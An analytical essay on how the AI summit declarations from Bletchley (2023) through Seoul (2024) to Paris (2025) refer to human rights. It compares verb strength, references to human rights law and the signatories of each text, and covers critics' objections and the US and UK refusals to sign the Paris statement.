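# Human rights language in the AI summit declarations, from Bletchley (2023) to Paris (2025)

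## Bletchley, November 2023: human rights in a declaration about safety

The AI summits are intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence, and governments have issued one or more short declarations at each. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and the UK held the second in May 2024, France the third in February 2025 and India the fourth in February 2026. Switzerland is to hold the next in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

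In 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed that the UK convene a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts. By the time the summit took place at Bletchley in 2023, its subject had become safety. The series has no founding treaty or permanent body to run it. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) still found informal structures, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas that each host largely sets, although governments had by then announced hosts through 2028. According to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, the theme has changed with the host, from "safety" to "action" to "impact".

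The declarations and statements that governments issue at these summits are not legally binding. Mathias Forteau studies such documents for the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law. He writes in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2025) that a non-binding agreement "must not, in itself, create any rights or obligations", and that a single international obligation is enough to make an agreement a treaty. In the Bletchley declaration, the governments "affirm", "welcome", "recognise" and "resolve", but the word "shall" does not appear.

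People argue over single words in these documents partly because governments themselves treat them as commitments of a kind. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* acknowledges that they "may carry significant moral or political weight", and the Australian foreign ministry's *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments* refers to a political commitment without legal rights or obligations. Forteau reports that several governments advise their negotiators to avoid even the word "agreement" in a non-binding document, and some told the UN that they do so in case anybody mistakes the result for a treaty.

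The wording of a declaration can also reappear in later agreements. In *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, a study of 47 AI governance documents, Qiu and Cheng (2026) borrow the term "incipient law" from the legal sociologist Philip Selznick for claims that have a good chance of later legal recognition. They apply it to the language of safety, which they think could prepare the ground for future treaties. Campaigners who want human rights in those treaties therefore have a reason to want them in today's declarations too.

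### Rights as a value and rights as law

A government can refer to human rights in a document in two ways. It can name them as a value that AI ought to respect, alongside dignity or trust. Or it can invoke international human rights law, the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect and protect rights. The United Nations says this law "lays down obligations which States are bound to respect". All UN member states have ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties, and four in five have ratified four or more.

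A statement that AI should respect human rights does not specify which rights are meant or who owes them to whom, whereas a reference to human rights law leads to numbered articles that a reader can look up. Qiu and Cheng illustrate this with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose principles the later treaties restate. Article 2, on equality and non-discrimination, bears on fairness in AI systems; Articles 8 to 11 bear on remedies and due process; and Article 12 bears on privacy and therefore on data protection.

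A summit text cannot create these duties, or cancel them by leaving them out. A government that cites the law concedes that the duties it already has extend to AI. The concession is modest, but critics can quote it back to the government. It is also common, since 33 of the 47 documents that Qiu and Cheng examined mention international human rights law, and documents that elaborate on human rights as a value usually tie that value to the law.

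Four questions bring out what any given rights clause (a passage containing the words "human rights") amounts to:

- How strong is the verb? There is a rough ladder here. Governments that "welcome" something approve of what already exists, those that "affirm" state a position of their own, and those that "resolve" or "commit" promise to do something.
- Are rights something AI serves, something AI threatens, or a duty of states? Talk of AI helping people to enjoy their rights is talk about benefits. Talk of protection admits that harm is possible. Neither need put a government under any scrutiny, which talk of duty does.
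- Is law named, whether a particular treaty or human rights law in general?
- Who is asked to act? It may be governments or companies, and it is often nobody in particular.

### Three clauses in three paragraphs

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses "human rights" three times in a body of about 1,135 words, once in each of the first three paragraphs. (The mention count excludes the title, the list of countries and the notes.) The fourth paragraph turns to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at the time, and the phrase does not appear again. By comparison, "frontier" appears eight times and "safety" twelve.

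In paragraph 1 the signatories welcome the international community's efforts so far to cooperate on AI, and list "to protect human rights and fundamental freedoms" among the purposes of that cooperation. It comes after growth, sustainable development and innovation, and before public trust. "Welcome" is a weak verb, and governments use it here to approve work already under way, much of it in other forums. Protection implies that something threatens rights, but the signatories do not say what. They cite no law and ask nobody to do anything next. The pairing with "fundamental freedoms" sounds legal, though Qiu and Cheng class such pairings as typical of human rights in the value sense.

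The clause in paragraph 2 has a better verb and a more optimistic subject. The signatories "affirm the need" for AI's opportunities "to be used for good and for all", and they list uses in health, education, clean energy and biodiversity, along with using AI "to realise the enjoyment of human rights". Here, rights are something that AI serves. The same paragraph opens by listing areas where AI is already used, including housing, employment and justice. Automated decisions in these areas can deprive a person of a home or a job, so a drafter could easily have mentioned the danger to rights there. The clause again cites no law, and it names no actor.

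Paragraph 3 turns to risk and contains the strongest of the three clauses. The signatories welcome "the recognition that the protection of human rights" needs to be addressed, together with transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, bias mitigation, and privacy and data protection. They call all these issues critically important and add that "we affirm the necessity and urgency of addressing them". The emphasis is real, and rights come first in the list. But welcoming a recognition that protection needs to be addressed is indirect wording, and it distances the governments from the people whose rights are at stake. Qiu and Cheng describe more generally how nouns such as "protection" turn an action that somebody ought to take into a settled state of affairs, which makes agreement easier and enforcement harder.

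Paragraph 3 also lists privacy, fairness and bias mitigation separately from "human rights", as though the phrase referred to something else, undefined. Human rights law covers both privacy and freedom from discrimination, and the latter is a large part of what people mean by fairness and bias mitigation.

The declaration's signatories use "resolve", their strongest verb, four times: for cooperation, joint action on frontier risks, a scientific research network and continued dialogue. They never use it for human rights. They come closest when they resolve to work together towards "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI", but "human-centric" describes AI that serves people, and the term refers to no particular right and carries no legal duty.

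The declaration mentions law twice, in the phrase "applicable legal frameworks". Both times, the phrase appears alongside "national circumstances" as a reason why countries may classify risks differently or take different approaches. The declaration never presents law as a common minimum standard.

The drafters could assign responsibility when they wanted to. In paragraph 7, the signatories affirm that those developing frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, and they mention safety testing and evaluations as means of meeting it. By contrast, no rights clause specifies an actor, a duty or a way to carry it out in definite terms.

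The declaration closes with a two-point agenda for addressing frontier AI risk. The first is to identify safety risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them. The second is for countries to develop risk-based policies, including more transparency from private developers, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and expertise inside government. Neither point addresses human rights, and the closest language is a subordinate phrase about "a wider global approach to understanding the impact of AI in our societies".

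A week later, the British government reported to Parliament on what it had achieved at the summit. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) repeats the declaration's phrase "responsible, trustworthy, and human-centric AI" but does not mention human rights. A ministerial summary is limited evidence, but it suggests which parts of the declaration's language mattered most to the host.

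### The signatories

The declaration ends with a list of twenty-eight countries and the European Union, under the heading "The countries represented were". A signatory here is a state or body listed as agreeing to the text; no parliament had to ratify it. The list includes the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, as well as most of the larger EU members in their own right. Ritchie and colleagues call the declaration the first major international one on AI safety that both the US and China signed.

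New Zealand joined the declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year late and after signing a text from the Seoul summit. Its minister, Judith Collins, said in the New Zealand government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety* that AI must be used responsibly and safely and in a way that is "people-focused and can be trusted". Her wording is a fair paraphrase of "human-centric", and it shows how easily a government can restate that part of the declaration without mentioning rights.

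The rights wording may be thin because the declaration needed the support of a wide range of countries, and China or Saudi Arabia would not have accepted more. Nothing in the declaration itself shows this, however. The explanation is also weakened by the fact that every UN member already has obligations under at least one core human rights treaty. A reference to "existing obligations" would have asked no state to take on anything new, so any objection must have been to being reminded of those obligations.

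### The critics and the organisers' reply

On 30 October, before the declaration was public, more than 100 organisations and individuals criticised the summit's agenda in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists the campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group as coordinators, and Amnesty International, Liberty, Article 19, Privacy International and Access Now among the signatories. They called the summit "a closed door event" and thought it too concerned with remote existential risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of present harm included workers dismissed by an algorithm, loan applicants profiled by postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing.

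Amnesty International made much the same case under its own name. In *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Damini Satija, who headed its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, urged that the meeting should not be led by "speculative discourses on 'existential threats'".

David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of the same lab criticised the declaration's wording directly in the week of the summit. In *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, published by PoliticsHome, they welcomed the references to the "protection" (paragraph 3) and "enjoyment" (paragraph 2) of rights. But they feared that the declaration paid "mere lip service to human rights", because the governments had not referred to their obligations under existing international human rights law and standards. They were right that the declaration does not mention those obligations.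 They also objected that the plans for measuring AI systems relied on technical evaluation, with no established way of assessing the effect on rights, and that no human rights groups had taken part in the summit. They said civil society was represented mostly by British think-tanks and academics.

Before the summit, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, explained why the focus would be limited to misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. It said this was "not to minimise the wider societal risks", including misinformation, bias and discrimination. It argued that those risks were best left to each country's domestic policy and to international processes already under way, including those at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima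 process. The organisers limited attendance to around 100 participants to keep the discussion small enough to be useful, while workshops beforehand gathered wider views.

Before Bletchley, catastrophic risk had no forum of its own. British debate about AI regulation had concentrated on bias, privacy and transparency for years, as Ritchie and colleagues show, and the same Lords committee that proposed a summit in 2018 had set aside superintelligent machines in favour of more mundane risks. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo written before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping the series on advanced AI mainly because no other forum was dedicated to it and a wider scope could entangle the meetings in broad social and regulatory disputes. They concede that the separation may be artificial. Participants at Bletchley seem to have felt the same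 difficulty. According to UK Parliament, they disagreed about which risks should come first but noted that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms were "not mutually exclusive".

The division of labour is a reasonable defence of the closing agenda but a much weaker one of the first three paragraphs. The governments had already decided to mention human rights there, and adding a few words to acknowledge their legal obligations would have taken no time away from biological weapons or loss of control. The two sides also had different culprits in mind, since the safety clauses place responsibility on the company that builds the model, while human rights law places it first on the state. Several of the letter's examples, including predictive policing, are things that governments do.

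The defence also depends on the other forums protecting human rights. ARTICLE 19's *AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* doubted that domestic policy would, arguing that the British government's existing position on AI governance was "not a human rights-oriented one". Nolan and Maryam had similar doubts about the Council of Europe, which was then negotiating a binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to their PoliticsHome article, the UK and the US were among the states trying to exclude the private sector from the treaty and add loopholes for national security. If so, the summit's host was leaving human rights to other forums while trying to weaken their protection in one of them.

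## Seoul, May 2024: two texts and two groups of signatories

The second summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024) and an annex on safety science. On the second, ministers from twenty-seven countries and an EU representative agreed the much longer *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three documents.

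Every party to the leaders' text also joined the ministers' statement a day later. The two texts are useful to compare because the same governments wrote both at the same summit, but seventeen more countries had to agree to the second.

### One mention by the leaders

The leaders' Seoul Declaration uses "human rights" once in about 680 words, including the opening list of participants. Paragraph 5 calls for more international cooperation on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity "to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights", along with fundamental freedoms and privacy. This is somewhat stronger than the Bletchley Declaration, which only welcomed existing cooperation and did not mention democracy or the rule of law.

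The sentence is hard to parse because the leaders string together several infinitives. Protecting human rights could be a purpose of the cooperation, which would make it a task for governments. It could also be something the leaders hope to achieve by harnessing "human-centric AI", which would again make rights a benefit of AI. On either reading, the leaders cite no human rights law and do not say what rights need protecting from. "The rule of law" is a principle about how states should govern, not a reference to a particular treaty.

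In paragraph 3 the leaders recognise the "particular responsibility" of organisations "developing and deploying" frontier AI. The corresponding passage at Bletchley covered only developers. Adding deployers could matter for rights, since a model often harms a particular person only once a body such as a benefits office or a police force uses it. But the leaders connect this responsibility to safety commitments that companies had made and do not mention rights there.

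The annex, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), runs to about 430 words and does not contain the phrase "human rights". The leaders commend the work of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, and propose sharing evaluations, data sets and information about models. They also list "monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" as a possible joint step. An institute could count a discriminatory benefits system among those harms, but the leaders do not ask it to. The annex therefore does not address the complaint David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty made after Bletchley, that there was no established way to assess AI's effect on rights.

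### Human rights law in a paragraph about weapons

The ministers use "human rights" twice in about 1,760 words. In paragraph 1.3 they recognise that AI could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, then affirm the importance of acting consistently with "relevant international law". Their examples are the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, UN Security Council Resolution 1540, and international human rights law, with the qualifier "in accordance with each state's obligations".

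The ministers go further than any Bletchley clause did by stating their own position, naming a body of law, and attributing the obligations to states. Nolan and Maryam had objected to the lack of this kind of reference.

The ministers mention human rights law in a paragraph about weapons, in a list of "relevant" international law. "Relevant" most naturally means relevant to weapons. On that reading, the clause covers how governments behave while they try to stop someone from making a nerve agent with a chatbot's help. It would be useful if a government proposed to read everyone's conversations to find the people doing this, but it does not extend to hiring or welfare. A campaigner could argue for a wider reading, since human rights law would be an odd item in the list if the ministers had only weapons in mind. States have human rights duties in any case, but the wording leaves open how far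 the ministers accepted in writing that those duties apply to AI.

Elsewhere in the statement, human rights received less attention than at Bletchley. In paragraph 1.1 the ministers list principles for "AI safety and security": transparency, interpretability and explainability, privacy, accountability, human oversight, and data management and protection. Most of these were also on Bletchley's list of issues needing urgent attention. The ministers left out human rights, which came first on that list, as well as fairness, ethics and bias mitigation. The words "fairness", "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in their statement. For anyone worried mainly about everyday uses of AI, the reference to human rights law in a paragraph about weapons does little to make up for these omissions.

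The same paragraph does improve on Bletchley in one respect. The ministers encourage all relevant actors, including AI companies, to seek to "assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts". At Bletchley, governments had asked for plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate" harmful capabilities. "Remedy" is new, and it implies that somebody has been harmed and is owed something. The wording resembles that of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard from 2011 under which companies should assess their adverse impacts on human rights, prevent or mitigate them, and help to put right the harm they cause. However, the ministers do not name the principles or add "on human rights" after "adverse impacts". The similarity may be accidental, and even if it is deliberate, companies can decide for themselves which impacts count.

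In the other rights clause, in paragraph 3.1, the ministers recognise AI's potential "especially in protecting human rights and fundamental freedoms", then mention social safety nets and disasters. They do not mention that AI might also endanger those rights.

The ministers mention workers briefly in paragraph 2.2, where they support the adoption of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance to reduce the burden on employees "while protecting rights and safety", but they do not specify which rights. In the next paragraph they are "committed" to widening access to AI resources "while respecting and safeguarding intellectual property rights", the only kind of right they attach to a commitment.

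The UK Government's announcement of the statement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, opens with three points: thresholds for severe risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons; collaboration on safety testing; and the importance of innovation and inclusivity. None of the three mentions rights. The ministers aimed to develop proposals for the thresholds before the Paris summit, but they set no such task for human rights.

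### "Each state's obligations": Germany and Saudi Arabia

A human rights treaty binds only the states that join it, so the qualifier in paragraph 1.3 means different things for different signatories. The two most general UN human rights treaties are covenants from 1966. One covers civil and political rights, such as free expression, assembly and a fair trial, and the other covers economic, social and cultural rights, such as work, health and education.

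Germany ratified both covenants on 17 December 1973, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* and its companion list for the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*. The MENA Rights Group's *Universal Periodic Review of Saudi Arabia* notes that Saudi Arabia has ratified neither. When other governments recommended ratification during a UN review of the country's human rights record, the Saudi authorities "merely noted" the recommendations, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Saudi Arabia*.

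Suppose Germany and Saudi Arabia both used facial recognition to identify everyone at a peaceful demonstration. Germany would have to justify this under the civil and political covenant, which protects assembly, but Saudi Arabia has no duty under that covenant. It does have duties under other treaties. Documents archived by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, show it reporting as a party to the UN bodies that monitor racial discrimination, discrimination against women and the rights of the child. Singling out people by race would therefore raise a question under a treaty Saudi Arabia has joined, but a critic who objected to people being singled out for attending a protest would need another source of law.

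Other signatories have gaps like Saudi Arabia's. Of the twenty-seven countries behind the ministers' statement, twenty-four are parties to the civil and political covenant. UNHCR's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* lists the other three, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as non-parties. Twenty-three are parties to the economic and social covenant, which the United States signed in 1977 but has never ratified. Singapore is party to neither covenant, yet its leader had endorsed the sentence about democratic values and human rights the day before. China, which endorsed neither Seoul text, ratified the economic and social covenant in 2001 but has only signed the civil and political one.

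The qualifier has no legal effect. Politically, it means that the ministers stopped short of proposing the covenants as a common minimum for AI. A government that has joined neither covenant can still endorse paragraph 1.3 in good faith.

### How far the signatories explain the wording

Brazil, China and Ireland were on the Bletchley list but are missing from the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. The statement does not explain the absences, and an absence is weak evidence that a government disliked the wording. Ireland belongs to the EU, whose representative signed, and China signed the next summit's text in Paris. China's absence did, however, deprive the British hosts of a talking point about the share of the world's population represented. The day after the summit, the minister Saqib Bhatti was still telling the House of Commons that the countries behind the Bletchley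 declaration represented most of the world's population, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records.

The leaders' group was smaller and more alike, consisting of the seven G7 members, the EU, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Seventeen more countries joined the ministers' statement on the second day, and it omits "democratic values" and "the rule of law". It also drops a reference to gender, mentioning only "socio-cultural and linguistic diversity" where the leaders had wanted to promote "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity". Since the original eleven had just endorsed all these words, the most likely explanation is that some of the newcomers objected to them, or that the drafters expected objections. The two texts cannot settle the matter, because the ministers also had a different job, which they describe as focusing on "actionable items".

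The same explanation does not work for human rights, because the larger group of ministers, which included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, mentioned human rights law and the smaller group of leaders did not.

A much larger group had gone further two months earlier. On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, without a vote (UN General Assembly, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, 2024). The United States led the resolution, and 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored it, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* reports that the Assembly stressed the respect, protection and promotion of human rights in the design, development, deployment and use of AI. GZERO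 Media (2024) quotes the resolution's most demanding passage, on refraining from or ceasing the use of any AI system that nobody can run "in compliance with international human rights law", or that puts people's enjoyment of their rights at undue risk.

That passage is stronger than any rights clause from Bletchley or Seoul. Under it, people should stop using an AI system that does not comply with human rights law. The resolution is no more binding than a summit declaration, and its adoption without a vote does not prove that all 193 members were enthusiastic. But China chose to co-sponsor it, which makes it hard to argue that the Bletchley clauses were weak because China would have refused anything stronger.

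The Seoul leaders welcomed the resolution in paragraph 8. They credited it with a "global understanding on the need for safeguards" and with the imperative to use AI for good, but left out its content on human rights. They could have repeated that language, which the whole UN membership had just accepted. Difficulty in reaching agreement is unlikely to explain the omission, since there were only eleven participants and they were like-minded.

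### The binding treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI on 17 May 2024, four days before the leaders met. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, open to countries outside Europe and covering the whole life of an AI system. The convention's full title refers to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the same combination the leaders used in paragraph 5. Yet the leaders mention the Council of Europe only in a list of organisations they want to engage with. In the same paragraph they welcome the non-binding UN resolution and the OECD's revised AI principles, also non-binding, but not the new treaty.

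The UK and the US had reportedly tried to exclude the private sector, and the outcome was a compromise. Article 3 requires governments to address the risks that arise from private companies' use of AI, but largely lets them choose how. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces declarations of these choices. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, and the EU will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen to take "other appropriate measures" instead.

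The UK, the US and the EU signed the treaty on 5 September 2024. By October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed, including seven of the twenty-seven countries behind the ministers' statement: Canada, Israel, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine, the UK and the US. Signing does not commit a state to carry out the treaty until it ratifies. Only the EU had done so, on 15 May 2026, at a Council of Europe meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It was still not in force nearly three years after the organisers of Bletchley had pointed to the Council of Europe as a forum for AI's wider harms.

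## Paris, February 2025: more rights wording, without the United States and the United Kingdom

France chose a wider subject than safety for the third summit, which India co-chaired. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists five topics for the meeting of 10 and 11 February: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. More than 1,000 people attended, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

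The governments' text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, or Paris Statement. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) uses "human rights" three times in a body of about 795 words. The Bletchley Declaration also uses the phrase three times, but in about 1,135 words. The phrase is therefore more frequent in the Paris text, appearing about once every 265 words, compared with about once every 380 in the Bletchley text.

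The three mentions of human rights in the Paris declaration are only slightly significant, because two of them fall within one phrase, "human rights law and the protection of human rights". The drafters could have cut one of those two with little loss of meaning.

### "Human rights based"

In paragraph 2, the signatories say that the summit's inclusive approach "will enable AI to be human rights based". The approach will also, they say, make AI human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. Human rights come first in their list, and no earlier summit text had described AI itself in terms of them.

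The phrase resembles an established UN term, "human rights-based approach", which means planning a programme by identifying who holds a right and who owes the matching duty. The Paris statement applies the words to AI instead of to the approach. Software has no duties, so the wording does not identify which government or company has to act. The verb is also weak, because "will enable" is a prediction about the effects of a meeting and does not commit the signatories to anything.

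The *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), a French translation by the Élysée's press service, moves the human rights phrase from the start of the list to the end. AI is to be "axée sur les droits de l'Homme et sur l'humain" (centred on human rights and on people), which puts human rights on the same footing as the vaguer "human-centric". A translation is weak evidence of what the negotiators meant, but this one suggests that the host did not treat "based" as a term of art.

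Paragraph 3 omits "human rights based". It lists six priorities, one of which is to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The last four adjectives match those in paragraph 2, in the same order, but "open", "inclusive" and "transparent" replace "human rights based" and "human-centric". Paragraph 3 also adds "taking into account international frameworks", which could cover human rights treaties, but could equally cover technical standards or trade rules.

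The omission matters because the next line begins "To deliver on these priorities", and none of the three measures that follow is about human rights. They are a platform to support public interest AI, work on AI's energy use that includes an observatory with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs.

### Human rights law as a question

The other two mentions are in paragraph 4, where the signatories "underline the need for a global reflection". The "questions" they list for this reflection include safety, sustainable development, innovation, respect for international law "including humanitarian law and human rights law", the protection of human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, and the protection of consumers and intellectual property.

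This is the only sentence in the texts from Bletchley to Paris that names human rights both as law and as something to protect. The signatories say they see a need to reflect on respect for human rights law, but they do not say they will respect it. A charitable reader would take them to mean that they should work out how the law applies to AI, which is a sensible aim, but they did not state it.

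The Élysée's translation repeats the preposition before each of the early items, so respect for international law is plainly one of the "questions". In the English, "questions of" could arguably cover only the first few items.

At Seoul, ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with human rights law, though in a paragraph about weapons. The Paris signatories referred to human rights law in a general passage on AI governance and left out the Seoul qualifier about each state's obligations, but they did not repeat the affirmation. For someone challenging a welfare algorithm, the wider scope is probably worth more than the affirmation, because they can at least quote the passage to a government that thinks human rights law has nothing to do with AI.

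The Paris statement is the first in the series to mention humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The mention is odd because a footnote in the English release, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits the text to civil uses of AI, which leaves out most of what humanitarian law governs. The likeliest explanation is that the drafters took the reference to humanitarian law and human rights law from stock diplomatic wording, in which case it would be unwise to read much into either term.

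Some of the Paris text draws on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that UN members adopted in September 2024. The Paris signatories cite it twice, and their opening aim, to bridge digital divides by speeding up progress towards the UN's development goals, closely follows its first objective. In some of the text's firmest language, they also "reaffirmed their commitment" in paragraph 4 to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which the Compact calls for.

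The Compact's third objective is a digital space that respects, protects and promotes human rights. The Paris signatories included the Compact's institutions in their statement but omitted that wording, much as the Seoul leaders had omitted the rights language of the General Assembly's AI resolution.

### What the count hides

The Paris text omits several related terms found in the earlier declarations. It does not include "fundamental freedoms", "privacy" or "accountability", or refer to fairness, bias or human oversight. It also leaves out "democratic values" and "the rule of law", which only the Seoul leaders had used.

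Losing the phrase "fundamental freedoms" matters less than losing the references to privacy and accountability, because the phrase adds little to a sentence that already mentions human rights. Privacy is a specific right, and AI systems that run on personal data clearly put it at risk. Accountability at least implies that somebody is responsible for what a system does.

The Paris declaration also gives more space to gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection, market concentration, energy use, working conditions and access to AI in poorer countries. A few of these are human rights subjects. The UN covenant on economic and social rights covers fair conditions of work and the equal rights of men and women, so a count of the words "human rights" misses some of the declaration's coverage of rights. However, the signatories propose to study AI's effects on work through observatories,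 and do not say that workers are entitled to anything.

The Paris statement barely addresses frontier AI, the main concern at Bletchley. The word "frontier" does not occur, and "risk" occurs once, compared with eighteen times in the Bletchley declaration. The single mention is of a risk to "information integrity", roughly the risk that false or manipulated content will spread. The Seoul ministers had hoped to prepare proposals on thresholds for severe risk before Paris. Transformer's *Leaked*, a news report on a draft of the statement, notes that the draft does not include the thresholds. The report also says that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

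Human rights take up a larger share of the Paris text mainly because the drafters removed several hundred words about dangerous models while keeping the number of rights mentions the same.

### Three versions, the same clauses

The draft that Transformer obtained is dated 30 January. EU governments worked from another version, circulated on 7 February as the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The rights clauses in both drafts match the final text word for word.

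The EU's copy does differ from the final text in a nearby sentence, where the signatories say they have "worked towards a mapping" of areas of AI governance. In the final text they merely take note of discussions in other forums. The January draft already has the final wording, so either the drafters changed the sentence and then changed it back, or the EU was circulating an outdated version.

EU delegations discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and sent written comments. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all of them voted to endorse the text on 6 February. Italy added the only statement, which did not mention human rights. In it, Italy reserved its position on joining the public interest AI platform because it did not yet have enough details.

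The drafts match, so no government won a change to the rights clauses in the last twelve days. Some may have asked for one, and the clauses may have been different in mid-January.

### Who signed

Reports of the number of signatories vary, partly because the Élysée issued two different lists on 11 February. The French release names 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, and the Canadian copy matches it. The English release has 73 numbered entries. It lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, which leaves 57 countries, the figure Tasioulas, Cofone and Green give in *Expert Comment*, a commentary from the University of Oxford. The French list looks like the corrected one.

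Most other signatory totals include regional bodies. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives a total of 60 countries, which is 58 plus the two regional bodies. CSIS gives 61 "countries and regional blocs", while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gives 61 countries plus the two regional bodies. Neither Élysée list contains 61 countries.

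The rest of the 73 entries are organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the AI company Hugging Face and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group. According to the English release, then, at least one rights organisation signed the text. The French release omits all of these organisations.

Six Bletchley signatories are missing from the Paris list of signatories: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the British and American absences drew much attention. China signed, as did India, which co-chaired the summit.

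China's signature is notable because the statement contains the phrase "human rights based". The state news agency Xinhua repeated the wording of paragraph 2 near the top of its report, which China Daily carried as *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025). Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a party to the UN covenant on civil and political rights, also signed. The Paris group was twice the size of the Bletchley group but accepted as many mentions of human rights, plus a reference to human rights law, so size alone does not keep rights out of a summit text. The group's size may help to explain why the wording requires so little, although the Seoul leaders' declaration, with only eleven parties, did not require much either.

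### The two refusals

The American government "declined to set out its reasons" for not signing, according to the Law Gazette, so its objections are known only from press reports and the vice-president's speech. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* cites a Politico report that the United States objected to the calls for "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI. CSIS adds multilateralism, diversity and environmental challenges to the reported objections. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that JD Vance used his speech to attack "excessive regulation" and said AI must stay "free from ideological bias".

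None of these accounts mentions human rights as a sticking point. This is some evidence that officials did not object to the phrase "human rights based", since it is in the same sentence as "inclusive", and those who complained about "inclusive" had presumably read both. But much of what governments mean by inclusion and diversity falls under equality and non-discrimination, which human rights law protects. Washington may have accepted the phrase and still disliked part of what it covers.

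Information integrity was the one risk the Paris signatories promised to keep addressing, and it was close to something the US government regarded as a pretext for censorship. Vance told the summit that preventing an adult from reading an opinion "that the government thinks is misinformation" was quite different from protecting a child from a predator. That promise would fit as a reason for the US refusal to sign, but no report names it as one.

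The United States did sign the New Delhi Declaration a year later. That declaration does not mention human rights, but the signature alone does not establish which differences in wording led the United States to sign.

The British government said somewhat more about its reasons. Its spokesman said on the day that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address "harder questions around national security". Both complaints were about omissions, but PYMNTS reported that a British government source had cited specific language that the UK could not get amended. Feryal Clark, a minister in the technology department, confirmed in March that the wording had been negotiated. Her written answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says Britain "agreed with much" of the declaration but could not reach agreement on all of it.

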